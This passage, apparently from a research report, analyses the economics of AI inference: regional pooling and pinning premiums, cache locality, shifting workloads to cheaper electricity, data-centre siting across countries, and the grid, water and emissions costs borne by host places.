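Here ρ is the correlation between the groups' demand, which is 0 if their demand is unrelated and 1 if it always rises and falls together. For eight groups with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.62, so pooling cuts the idle share from 15% to 9.3% and the reserve from 12% to 7.5%. Useful output rises from 59.6% to 66.9% of the maximum, and each token costs about 11% less than it would if the groups were kept separate.

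That is close to the 10% that Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral charge for pinned inference, though this may be a coincidence. Kingsley's groups are companies that share a building rather than regions, and the correlation is an assumption.

A pool of neighbouring regions may save less than a worldwide pool because their working hours overlap. Offices in Paris, Frankfurt and Stockholm, for example, open and close at about the same time. By the formula, if demand in eight European regions had a correlation of 0.8, pooling them would cut the cost of a token by only about 3%. Adding more European regions wouldn't help much, because the correlation caps the savings.

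*SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied actual regional demand using the times and countries in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The load in each of five regions varied over the day by a factor of between about 3 and 33, while the combined load varied by a factor of only 1.3. Reserving enough chips for the combined peak cost 40.5% less than reserving enough for each region's own peak.

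Renting extra chips only for the busy hours would cost 2.2 times as much as the shared reservation, even if a company could predict demand perfectly. At Amazon, eight H100 chips cost $98.32 an hour without a commitment and $37.56 with a three-year one.

The team then built a system that forwards requests to another continent only when every local chip is full. In tests with up to twelve copies of a small Llama model across the United States, Europe and Asia, it cut the total cost by 25% compared with keeping all requests local. Sending a request to another region adds as much as 200 milliseconds of delay.

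If pooling saves 25%, separate regions cost a third more than a shared pool. Yet the companies charge only 10% more for pinned inference, probably because most customers don't pin their requests. When pinned customers in Europe are asleep, the provider can use the European chips for unpinned requests from elsewhere. It needs extra chips only if the pinned requests alone exceed what the region can handle. The cost of pinning would then depend on how many customers choose it, and would be highest in small regions where nearly all the demand is local.

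The two percentages also measure different things, since the 25% is a share of the cost of chips and the 10% is a share of the price, which has to cover other expenses too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found, in a small sample of 18, that models with 1% higher training costs had prices about 0.43% higher. If running the chips makes up half of a model's price, a 10% premium covers a 20% rise in that running cost.

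### Caches that stay in one region

When a request begins with text that the chips have already processed, such as a program's standing instructions, the provider can reuse the stored results and skip most of the first stage of processing. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) reports that this reduces the cost of long prompts by 50% to 90%, but only within one cluster of machines. A router has a record only of what the chips in its own region have stored. A chip in Frankfurt therefore has to process a document from the beginning even if a chip in Virginia has already processed it.

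tianpan.co's *Multi-Region AI Deployment*, a blog post for engineers, argues that this makes European inference more expensive. A smaller pool of users means that fewer requests share the same opening text, so the cache is less useful. A new version of a model also makes the old cache worthless, and each region then has to build a new one. The reasoning is sound, but the post has no measurements to show how large the effect is.

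Two research teams measured this using data from WildChat, but they counted different things. Ling and colleagues looked only at openings that at least two people had used, and found that about 17% of the reuse of shared text crossed from one region to another. Xia and colleagues averaged over pairs of requests, most of which were unrelated, and found that requests from different regions had only 2.5% of their opening text in common. The results are compatible because a few popular openings can produce a lot of reuse across regions even when most requests are unrelated.

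Suppose a cache covers 60% of a company's input, and the company loses 17% of that benefit. The share of input that the chips have to process from scratch rises from 40% to about 50%, which is a quarter more work in the first stage. The second stage, in which the model writes the answer, takes as long as before. Costs would therefore rise more for a company that sends long documents and gets short answers than for one that asks short questions and gets long answers.

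This loss probably doesn't explain today's premium for pinned inference, because customers with global routing don't share caches between regions either. Global routing could even reduce cache reuse for some of them, since the provider might send two similar requests to different continents. Xia and colleagues found that requests from the same user had between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much text in common as requests from different users, so keeping a user in one place preserves most of the benefit. Separate caches better explain why small regions cost more to run than large ones.

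That could change if providers adopt a system like KVCompass, which keeps an index of what each region has stored and sends each request to the chip that can answer it soonest. Sending a request to a distant cache helps only if it saves more processing time than the trip adds, so the shared text has to be at least a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long, depending on the distance. Customers who pin their requests to Europe couldn't use a cache in Virginia, so the gap in cost between pinned and global inference would grow.

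### Compliance, and what customers will pay

A provider that promises to keep data in one region can't send requests to another continent when machines fail, as it normally might. Its engineers have to set up backups within the region, record where each request ran, and test new versions separately. Lawyers and auditors have to check the arrangements. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of this work, and the extra return that investors want for political and environmental risks, in a World Bank model of where companies can provide cloud services most cheaply.

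Much compliance work costs the same however many tokens a region serves. If it costs $500,000 a year, a provider would have to add about $0.42 to the price of each million tokens to cover it in a region that handles 100 billion tokens a month, but about $0.04 in a region that handles ten times as many. Compliance can therefore be a serious expense in a small country and hardly noticeable in a large market with the same rules.

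The regional premium may also be higher than the extra cost of providing the service there. Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. To do it, a seller must know which customers will pay more and prevent the others from reselling to them.

Pinned inference meets both conditions. A German hospital that must keep its data in Europe identifies itself by choosing the European option, while customers with no such obligation choose global routing and pay less. Nobody can buy global inference and resell it as European, because the location has to be fixed before the request runs. Chatbot subscriptions can work similarly. OpenAI's lower price for ChatGPT Go in India makes sense if people there are less willing or able to pay, regardless of what it costs to answer their questions.

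Competition limits how much a seller can charge. If ten companies offer the same open-weight model in Frankfurt, a customer can leave any that charges too much. A customer that needs a particular closed model has fewer alternatives, although it may be able to buy the model through more than one cloud company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all charge a premium of exactly 10%. They could have similar costs, be copying each other's prices, or have just chosen a convenient round number, so the match doesn't prove that they are overcharging.

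### What a price list can reveal

Published prices reflect all these causes together, so they can't show how much each one contributes. They can still be evidence against some explanations, because different causes would produce different price patterns.

Mistral charges the same premium for Europe and the United States, so local costs such as electricity and land are unlikely to be the cause. Amazon's rates do vary by region, and local costs, competition or regional chip shortages may all play some part.

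Anthropic adds 10% to the price of both input and output, so the premium isn't a precise charge for separate caches. Such a charge would apply mainly to input, because a cache doesn't help the model write its answer.

Anthropic discounts batch jobs but still adds 10% when the customer pins them to a region. If this premium were a precise charge for keeping enough chips for busy hours, customers who could wait until night would pay less of it, or none. Idle capacity could explain why the premium exists, but the premium doesn't vary with the cost of that capacity for each job.

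The premium in dollars also depends on the model. It is $4 per million output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. This difference would match the cost of pinning if Fable 5.2 needed four times as much chip time per token as Sonnet 5.5. If it needs less, Anthropic earns more from pinning the expensive model than the extra capacity costs. Anthropic's price list doesn't include chip time, so a customer can't tell which is true.

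Compliance work and price discrimination are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since either could produce a flat percentage on every model. Comparing competing offers of the same open-weight model in the same region would give a better indication, because competition should remove most of any premium unrelated to cost. But a company whose chips are all in one place may charge nothing extra for pinning simply because its requests never go anywhere else, which weakens the comparison.

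Outsiders would need figures that sellers don't publish to determine why prices differ. *DICOMPUTE* recommends separate accounts for what the customer pays, what the provider earns after expenses, and what the hardware, electricity and labour cost the economy as a whole. A price list shows only the first, and only for customers without a negotiated discount.

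## Which workloads can move to cheaper places, and what does moving save?

Work that can wait, such as an overnight batch of documents, can run on almost any continent, but live conversation mostly has to stay near the user. In simulations, moving work to places and hours with cheap power cut electricity bills by roughly 10% to 35%. That would usually lower the total cost of inference by less than 3%, because electricity is a small part of it. There is little public evidence that anyone moves inference to follow electricity prices. Customers can save about 9% by letting the provider choose the location.

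### Who gains when work moves

Customers and providers can save on different things when a request leaves its home region. The customer avoids the regional premium. AWS recommends global routing to Bedrock customers who want to cut costs, and says it saves about 10% compared with routing inside one geography. The software company that pinned Claude Fable 5.2 to the United States would cut its bill by 9.1% by removing that restriction.

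The customer saves that amount wherever the request then runs, so the provider keeps any savings from cheaper electricity. Customers who can wait for results save far more, because Anthropic discounts batch jobs by 50%.

Cheap power saves the provider very little by comparison. *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2026) simulated three data centres running open-weight models. Electricity cost about $42 per billion tokens when the schedule ignored price differences between the sites, and about $29 when it took them into account. The saving is about $12 per billion tokens, while the 10% premium on output from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is $1,000 per billion. Sonnet may need much more electricity per token than the models in the study, but even at ten times as much, the saving would be only $120 per billion.

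### The conditions for moving a task

In *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, Luo and Yang (2026) set out when a provider should run a task somewhere else. In their model, a request goes to a service node near the user, which passes the work to a compute node, where the chips are, and then sends back the answer. The service node stays where it is, and the provider chooses the compute node.

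The first limit is the latency budget, the longest delay the task can tolerate:

user to service node + (rounds × service node to chips) + queue + computation ≤ latency budget

A round is one exchange between the service node and the chips. A simple question may need only one, while a background agent that searches documents and uses other programs may need ten. If each round takes 100 milliseconds, ten add a second. Distance therefore delays an agent more than a chatbot, but people also tend to allow agents more time to respond.

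The law must also allow the task to run at the candidate site, and the site must have suitable chips. Otherwise, the task can't move there, however cheap the electricity is.

Capacity also limits how much work can move. A provider can't send a site more work than its free computing power can handle, so one customer's batch job can fill a cheap site and force the next customer's job elsewhere. A site can also become too slow before it is full. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, simulated this while trying to cut emissions rather than costs. When a simple rule sent requests to the cleanest sites as aggressively as possible, up to 55% of requests missed their response-time targets. A planner that accounted for each site's load cut emissions by a similar amount, and on average only 3% of requests missed their targets. The emissions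 savings shrank as the whole system got busier, because the best sites had less room.

Moving has costs of its own, which Luo and Yang divide into four:

- **State:** the provider has to send or rebuild the conversation history and other information the task depends on.
- **Cache:** the new chips lack the stored results of earlier processing, so they have to repeat that work.
- **Data transfer:** cloud companies charge for sending data between regions.
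- **Model copies:** the new site needs a copy of the model, and of any documents the model searches.

The provider then compares the cost of running the task at home with the cost at each site that passes the tests. Electricity costs the energy the chips use, times the site's PUE, times the local price per kilowatt-hour. Luo and Yang also include carbon emissions and a penalty for delay, and let the operator decide how much weight each one gets. For a company that cares only about money and meets its latency limit, moving pays if:

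electricity savings > state + cache + data transfer + model copies

This break-even condition leaves out the cost of the chips because Luo and Yang are asking where to send work among existing data centres. This omission is reasonable if both sites have idle chips. If the cheaper site is busy, the opportunity cost of using its chips can be much larger than the electricity savings.

### An overnight job and a voice assistant

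Suppose an insurer in Frankfurt wants a large collection of documents summarized by morning. The job takes 1,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for ten hours. As in the earlier example, each chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and the PUE is 1.2. Electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour in Frankfurt and $0.04 at a distant site.

- In Frankfurt: 1,000 × 1.2 × $0.12 = $144
- At the distant site: 1,000 × 1.2 × $0.04 = $48
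- Electricity savings: $96

The documents and summaries come to 20 gigabytes of text. At an assumed transfer charge of $0.05 per gigabyte, sending them costs $1. The job has no conversation to continue and an empty cache matters little, so the provider saves about $95 if the distant site already has the model. If the provider also has to send a 700-gigabyte copy of the model, that costs $35 and the savings fall to $60. If the documents are scanned pages totaling 2,000 gigabytes, sending them costs $100, which is more than the move would save, so the job should stay in Frankfurt.

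A delay of a second or two makes no difference to a job that takes all night, but the distant site still needs enough free chips, and the data must be allowed to go there. If the site has only 50 free chips, the job takes 20 hours and the insurer doesn't get its summaries by morning. If the documents contain medical records that must stay in the EU, the provider can't use a site outside the EU, however cheap it is.

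Frankfurt's chips may also be idle overnight, when it is working hours elsewhere. At October's rent of $2.74 per chip-hour, moving the job to a busy site could save the provider about $95 on power but lose it $2,740 in rent.

Suppose a voice assistant in Frankfurt has to start replying within 300 milliseconds. If a request takes 20 milliseconds to reach the service node, 20 to get through the queue and 150 to compute the start of the answer, that leaves 110 milliseconds for the network between the service node and the chips. If the assistant needs two rounds between them, each can take at most 55 milliseconds.

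Northern Virginia is about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so light in a glass fibre takes 65 milliseconds to get there and back, which is over the limit even with a perfect network. Stockholm is about 1,200 kilometres from Frankfurt. A round trip there takes at least 12 milliseconds, so it could meet the limit.

The provider still has to check that moving would save money. If one reply uses 1 watt-hour at the chips and power in Stockholm costs $0.04 per kilowatt-hour, moving it saves about a hundredth of a cent. If the conversation moves partway through, the Stockholm chips have to process everything said so far. At $2.74 an hour for a chip, an extra eighth of a second of processing would cancel the saving. A provider might start the conversation in Stockholm and keep it there, but it has no reason to move it halfway through.

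### Which tasks moved in the simulation

Luo and Yang simulated ten places, including Virginia, Frankfurt, Singapore, Dubai and São Paulo. They used published delays between Microsoft's cloud regions and public prices for data transfer, and based electricity prices partly on market data. They assumed the mix of tasks, the capacity of each site and the hourly changes in emissions, and left out legal limits. The simulation is simplified, so it can show how different tasks respond to the same conditions but not how much of the world's inference would move.

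The table shows the results of a run in which Luo and Yang extended the usual latency budgets by 50%. An "energy site" is a place chosen mainly for its cheap or clean electricity.

| Type of task | Usual latency budget | Stayed near the user or in a regional hub | Went to an energy site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat and assistants | 100–300 milliseconds | About 100% | About 0% |
| Standard online questions | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 86.8% | 13.2% |
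| Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Offline batch jobs | Minutes to hours | 20.9% | 79.1% |

Nearly all live chat (98.6%) stayed local and didn't even go to a regional hub. Much of the difference between workload types follows from the latency budgets Luo and Yang gave them. The batch result is more informative, because a fifth of that work stayed out of the energy sites despite having hours to spare, which suggests that capacity and moving costs can keep work in place even when latency doesn't.

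Across all tasks, weighted by energy, 37.8% of the work moved and the electricity bill fell by 9.9%. A rule that considered only price moved 50.8% of the work and saved 10.7%, less than one percentage point more. When Luo and Yang raised the moving costs, 28.9% of the work moved and the savings fell to 7.8%. A provider can therefore get most of the benefit from the most profitable moves, without moving half its work.

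Many of these moves were also fairly short. The largest flow, 5.9% of all work, went from Virginia to Oregon, and the next largest went the other way. Customers who require their requests to stay in the United States would allow both. The third largest went from Frankfurt to London, and customers who require processing in the EU would not allow it.

### Following the price from hour to hour

Electricity prices vary by time of day as well as by place, so the cheapest site in the morning may not be the cheapest by evening. *Chase* (Sandor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of wholesale prices in four European regions in May 2025, during which the cheapest region changed 31 times. Prices ranged from minus €205 to more than €200 per megawatt-hour. A negative price means that sellers pay buyers to take electricity, which often happens when wind and solar farms produce more than people need.

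The team at the University of Edinburgh built Chase, a program that follows these prices. It first plans seven days ahead, setting how much of each job to finish in each six-hour block. Every hour, it then uses the latest prices and free capacity to assign each job a region and a number of chips. Training jobs can pause until power gets cheaper, provided they meet their deadlines. Inference services have to keep running, but they can move between regions that meet their latency targets. Chase compares all the jobs, so the cheapest hours go to those that use the most power.

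The team tested Chase on 16 NVIDIA GH200 chips, split into one group with German electricity prices and another with Finnish prices. Over 24 hours and six jobs, Chase cut the electricity cost by 61% compared with leaving each job where it started. At one point, when German power became cheap, Chase moved an inference service from the German group to the Finnish one. The service's electricity cost more there, but the move freed German chips for a training job that used more power.

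For longer tests, the researchers emulated 128 chips in Finland, France, Germany and Spain, using programs that waited as long as the real jobs would have taken and replaying actual electricity prices. Chase cut energy costs by 27% to 35% on volatile markets, compared with at most 20% for the better of two earlier systems. In a week when a fifth of the hours had negative prices, it could make money by using electricity.

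Those percentages compare Chase with the most expensive scheduler in each test. In the test with the 35% saving, that scheduler was an earlier system that never moved jobs between regions. Sending each job to the cheapest region with room when it arrived, and leaving it there, cost 7% less than that system, and Chase cost about 30% less than this simpler approach. When prices were stable, Chase saved 12% against the most expensive scheduler.

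Most of Chase's savings came from waiting rather than moving jobs. When the researchers slowed the network between regions so much that Chase stopped moving jobs, it still saved 25.6% compared with the simpler approach. With a connection ten times faster, it saved 30.4%, so the ability to move jobs partway through added about five percentage points.

That matters for inference because much of it can't wait. Chase saved 30.0% compared with the simpler approach when 80% of the jobs were training, but only 16.9% when 80% were inference. The second figure is a better guide to what an inference provider could save, although that mix of jobs still includes some training.

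The savings also depend on having spare chips. In the volatile weeks, they shrank when the researchers raised the load from 40% to 70% of capacity, because more jobs were competing for the same cheap hours. A legal restriction that keeps a job in one region has a similar effect, because Chase can delay the job but can't move it.

A real company might save less because of factors the test left out. Wholesale prices don't include grid charges or taxes. A company that buys power at a fixed price gains nothing from an unusually cheap hour unless it can sell the electricity it doesn't use. Sandor and colleagues also warn that if AI companies moved enough work to the cheapest place, they could raise electricity prices there.

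### Loading the model first

A chip can't process a request until the model is in its memory, but many plans for moving inference treat any free chip as ready to use. Du and colleagues tested how much this matters, using electricity prices from three US regions, records of actual requests to OpenAI's models, and three open-weight models that could run at any of the three sites.

They treat a copy of a model like a power station that takes time to start. While the copy is loading, it uses chips and electricity but can't serve requests, so the operator has to predict where requests will go and start loading copies there in advance. Each site also has a limit on its electricity, and each copy can serve only a limited number of requests before its responses become too slow.

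The table compares five ways of planning. The total cost includes electricity and a penalty for requests the data centres couldn't serve. It excludes the cost of the chips.

| Plan | Demand served | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that models load instantly | 67.4% | $134,850 |
| Looks only 30 minutes ahead | 95.4% | $31,320 |
| Never moves the models | 97.7% | $21,050 |
| Allows for loading but ignores price differences | 100% | $12,560 |
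| Allows for loading and price differences | 100% | $8,920 |

The plan that assumed instant loading failed to serve nearly a third of the demand. It did worse than never moving the models, because it kept sending requests to places that weren't ready. Its electricity cost per token was also the lowest of the five plans, about $24 per billion tokens, because it left out the extra capacity at expensive sites that was needed to serve all the demand. Electricity cost per token is therefore a misleading way to compare plans unless they serve the same demand.

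The last two plans both served all requests, so the 29.0% difference between them comes entirely from electricity. Part of the saving depended on acting early. Requests for DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the three models, peaked at about 23:00, but the best plan began loading extra copies at two sites at about 21:30, as electricity was becoming scarce and expensive at the third. An operator that has to prepare an hour and a half in advance will find it hard to use a price drop that lasts 15 minutes.

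Operators could keep model copies loaded at every site instead, but those copies use electricity even when they have no requests. Topcu and colleagues measured about 72 watts for each A100, an older NVIDIA chip, with a model loaded but no requests to process. That is 18% of the chip's 400-watt maximum, and the rest of the server needs power too. Moving a request away from an expensive site therefore saves only part of the associated electricity unless the provider also unloads the model. The best plan in the three-site study kept some copies loaded when demand fell, because reloading them would have taken time and energy.

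### A small part of the total cost

A 30% cut in the electricity bill is much less than a 30% cut in the cost of inference. Since hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of compute in the model by Lokshin, electricity is under a tenth. Combining this with the savings that Sandor and colleagues measured gives:

30% × less than 10% = less than 3% of total cost

This is a calculation from two sources, neither of which reported the result. It assumes that moving the work doesn't change the cost of the chips. The next table gives the same calculation for the other savings in this section. One column uses 10% as an upper limit for electricity's share of total cost, and the other uses the 3.7% from Kingsley's model.

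| Source of the savings | Cut in electricity cost | Cut in total cost if electricity is 10% | Cut in total cost if electricity is 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, best result on volatile prices | 35% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Du and colleagues | 29.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Chase, mostly inference | 16.9% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Luo and Yang | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The rows use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they give a rough range of savings, mostly below 3%. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on inference, a 1% cut would still save $100 million a year. That could easily pay for the engineers who build the system, though a small company might not save enough to cover their salaries.

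The savings disappear if a provider has to buy extra chips to make room for the work it moves. At Kingsley's fixed cost of $2.65 per chip-hour, each extra hour that a chip sits idle would cancel the electricity savings on about 28 hours of moved work.

Providers have more to gain from keeping their chips busy than from finding cheaper electricity. Xia and colleagues saved 25% by sharing chips between continents, several times what cheaper electricity would save. The two goals often conflict, because a provider trying to fill idle chips would send work to wherever people are asleep, even if power there costs more.

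### Do companies move inference to save on electricity?

Amazon moves inference between regions, but the benefits it describes come from sharing chips rather than from finding cheap power. When the service launched, it used the customer's chosen region whenever possible, to keep delays short, and used other regions when that one was too busy, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference* (2024). A year later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) described worldwide routing as a way to make better use of available resources and process more requests.

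Google has moved computing work in response to electricity grid conditions since 2020, though not mainly to get a lower price. It built a system that assigned energy-intensive tasks to data centres when their local grids had plenty of renewable power. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* that Google now also uses this ability to get new data centres connected to the grid sooner. Utilities agree to supply the power if Google will use less when demand is highest. In February 2026, for example, Google cut power use at an Oklahoma data centre during a winter storm at the local utility's request.

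By March 2026, Google had agreements of this kind covering 1 gigawatt of demand. That is how much Google could reduce its demand, not how much work it regularly moves. Terrell (2026), Google's head of advanced energy, writes in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that Google can limit or shift some of its machine-learning work, but only at certain locations. Terrell doesn't separate training from inference.

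Tom Wilson of the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, told Wittenberg that faster grid connection was the real incentive for large cloud companies. Utilities had long offered factories cheaper power in return for flexibility, but that offer didn't attract technology companies. They became interested when flexibility could get them connected months or years earlier. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* likewise finds that starting sooner is worth more than cheaper power.

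At least one company has publicly described moving inference because of the grid. Emerald AI, a startup whose software adjusts data centres' power use, described a demonstration that shifted inference from Virginia to Chicago to relieve Virginia's grid during a winter peak, while keeping delays low. In a later test in Oregon, its software did respond to actual market prices, but it reduced that site's power use instead of sending the work elsewhere.

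Customers have a clearer reason than providers to let requests move, because global routing lowers their bills immediately. Global routing also gives them access to more capacity, so the discount alone doesn't show how many chose it to save money. Providers could be following electricity prices without announcing it, and customers with global routing would see no difference in their bills. But providers have so little to gain that they would probably use power prices mainly to choose between sites that already have the model loaded and chips to spare.

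## Why are data centres built where they are, and what do host places gain and lose?

Companies build data centres mainly where they can get power and permits soonest, provided they trust the government and can reach customers from there. Cheap electricity matters less. Host places gain tax revenue, investment and some influence over the owners, but few permanent jobs, and they may have to bear costs for the grid, water and pollution. A place that can approve projects quickly is better able to set conditions, though competing on speed can weaken environmental checks.

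### What a year of delay costs

A provider can only send work to places that already have chips, so the choice of where to build data centres limits where work can be sent later. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled that choice in *The Compute Coalition*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their financial model estimates what a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries would be worth to a large cloud company.

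The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts future money at about 6% a year, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar later. It assumes that each NVIDIA GB200 chip initially earns $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. The results are averages across two ways of getting power: waiting for a grid connection, or running gas generators on site until the connection is ready.

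On these assumptions, an American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that the owner would lose in different circumstances.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
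| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A full data centre of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month at first, so a loss of only $543 million for a whole year may seem low. But a late owner still gets twelve years of income, and also pays for the chips later. Discounting alone accounts for most of the loss:

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) = $566 million

Delay therefore costs a roughly fixed percentage of a data centre's value, while doubling the electricity price costs about the same however profitable the site is. Which costs more depends on chip rents. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the value. If a fall in revenue works the same way, a lasting drop of about 11% would reduce the value to $8.1 billion, and a year's delay would then cost no more than doubling the electricity price. The fall in chip rents in late 2026 could be that large. Phillips-Robins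 and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres earn less.

Delay can also cost more than the model accounts for. A company that trains its own AI models may lose customers to a competitor that gets its chips running first, and a builder that has borrowed money pays interest while it waits.

### Ten countries compared

A data centre was worth the most in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5% more than in the United States, which ranked second. Finland and Canada took the next two places, India was fifth, and France, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom took the next four. Germany was last. The order largely follows how long a project takes to get running.

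| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Rank by value |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | 1 |
| United States | 24 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 6 to 9 |
| South Korea | 40 | 6 to 9 |
| Germany | 42 | 10 |

These times start when a company has its main permits and a plan for power, so they leave out the search for a site and the early planning, which can add years. The data-centre operator Colt took six years to open a site in Mumbai after it bought the land.

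Small changes in timing alter the ranking. If American projects were nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE, and if they were a year slower, it would fall to fifth. India would rise to second if its projects were a year faster. The ranking that puts the UAE first also doesn't account for the war between the United States and Iran, in which Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. In a scenario with a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. With a longer war, it falls 7.8% behind and ranks sixth.

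The appendix on method shows why the order at the top of the table is uncertain. For the United States, the team used 20 large projects tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI. Those with on-site power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues had grown and partly because Epoch's list may favour unusually fast projects. The UAE figure depends largely on a single project. The two-month gap between the two countries is smaller than the five months the team added by judgement, so either could be first. These uncertainties are less likely to account for Germany's 18-month disadvantage.

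The team has moderate-to-high confidence in its American timings and moderate-to-low confidence in the rest. It worked mostly from public data, and companies keep much of the relevant information private.

The ranking also assumes that a data centre earns the same income in every country, which may matter even more. When the team checked what Google and Amazon charged to rent chips, most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. By the model's ratio, 23% more revenue would add about 39% to the value of a data centre, over ten times the UAE's lead. That premium applies only to chips rented on demand and may not last, but regional prices could still change the ranking as much as build times do.

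### Why Malaysia has more data centres than Kyrgyzstan

The contrast between Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia, neither of which the Carnegie model covers, shows what a comparison of costs can miss. Kyrgyzstan was the cheapest potential producer in Lokshin's trade model but has hardly any data-centre capacity. Malaysia ranked only in the middle, yet it has attracted 184.7 billion ringgit ($43.6 billion) of data-centre investment, according to Daiss in *AI Deepens the Global North-South Energy Gap*.

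Lokshin attributes the difference between cheap producers and successful hosts to institutions. Buyers and lenders want data rules that courts will enforce, regulation that doesn't change suddenly, reliable power contracts, and a government on good terms with their own. Cheap power saves too little to make up for more than a small weakness in these areas.

Customers also draw data centres to developing countries. IFC (2026), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lists several attractions, including strong local demand, closeness to economic centres, and anchor customers, which are large tenants, such as cloud companies, whose contracts help the builder raise money. Malaysia is next to Singapore, and the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, noted in 2024 that Singapore's demand had helped Malaysia add 210 megawatts of capacity. Kyrgyzstan is landlocked and has no neighbour like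 Singapore.

Kyrgyzstan might have a better chance with work that doesn't need to run near users. GZERO Media reports that companies choose training sites mainly by the availability of electricity, but want inference sites closer to users. Overnight batches of inference can also run far from users. But a company that sends its documents or an unreleased model to Kyrgyzstan still has to trust the country with them, so the institutional problem remains.

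Malaysia is only partly an exception among poorer countries, since it is much richer than Kyrgyzstan. In June 2025, according to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to other companies. Upper-middle-income countries, including Malaysia, had 18%, and lower-middle-income countries, including Kyrgyzstan, had 5%. The poorest countries had less than 0.1%.

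### What a host gains

A data centre brings construction work, tax revenue and some permanent jobs, though the jobs can be few. In one African project, $300 million from an American government lender paid for 31.3 megawatts of capacity and created about 100 direct jobs. Tax revenue can be worth more to the host than the jobs, unless the government has waived it to attract the project.

The host government also gains influence. It can tax the owner, inspect the building, enforce data residency rules, and require the owner to work with local companies. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site can't easily leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host therefore has more say over AI than a country that only buys it from abroad, particularly if foreign suppliers ration access in a crisis.

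That influence is limited because the host doesn't automatically control the models in a data centre owned by an American company, and those models soon fall behind newer ones without updates from their developers.

A local data centre also doesn't guarantee that people nearby can use a particular model in it. Amazon has data centres in Cape Town, for example, but offers the Claude 5.5 models there only with global routing. Under Brazil's new tax scheme, data centres must reserve 10% of their capacity for the domestic market, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Lula sanciona regime tributário para estimular instalação de data centers no Brasil* (2026). This may give Brazilian companies access to chips, but a closed model will run on them only if its developer agrees.

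Because customers can buy compute from other countries, the World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of domestic data centres before promoting them. For a small country, buying inference from abroad may be cheaper than attracting a data centre with public money.

### Who pays for the grid

A large data centre may need new power lines, substations and backup power stations. If the utility recovers the cost from all its customers, households pay part of it. Suppose the new equipment costs $30 million a year and the utility serves a million households. If the data centre pays $20 million and households pay the rest, each household's bill rises by $10 a year. If the company cancels the project after the utility has built everything, the increase could be $30 a year.

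Utilities have reason to worry about cancellations. Developers often apply for more connections than they need, sometimes for the same project in several places. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay for them. In 2024, the EU's energy regulators found that overestimates of peak demand caused delays and raised electricity prices for everyone.

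A data centre can also lower other customers' bills. If it pays for its own equipment and uses power lines with spare capacity, the utility can spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. The effect on households therefore depends on who pays for upgrades and how much spare capacity the grid already had.

### Water and emissions in the UAE, India and Kenya

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the water use and emissions of the same 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips in several countries that want their own AI infrastructure. The chips and their servers draw 1.31 megawatts. The estimates assume that the chips run at full power all year in a data centre with a PUE of 1.80, which is typical of ordinary company facilities in hot places. Large cloud companies have much lower PUEs, and at a PUE of 1.20, emissions would be a third lower.

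| | UAE | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a year, with evaporative cooling | 34.3 million litres | 22.9 million litres | 13.7 million litres |
| Water per kilowatt-hour used by the computers | 3.0 litres | 2.0 litres | 1.2 litres |
| Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from the grid | 468 grams | 670 grams | 95 grams |
| Carbon dioxide a year | 9,624 tonnes | 13,795 tonnes | 1,964 tonnes |

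The emissions differ because the countries generate electricity from different sources. India gets about 71% of its electricity from coal, while Kenya gets about 90% from clean sources, including geothermal, hydroelectric and wind power. The same computing in Sweden would emit only 412 tonnes. A country that requires AI to run at home may therefore cause far more emissions than one that sends the work abroad.

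These are averages for each country's whole grid. The extra power for a new data centre may come from whichever station can increase its output, which could be a gas or diesel plant even on a clean grid. Emissions also vary within a country. Syed and colleagues put them at about 450 grams per kilowatt-hour on parts of India's coast, where data centres can use nearby wind and solar power.

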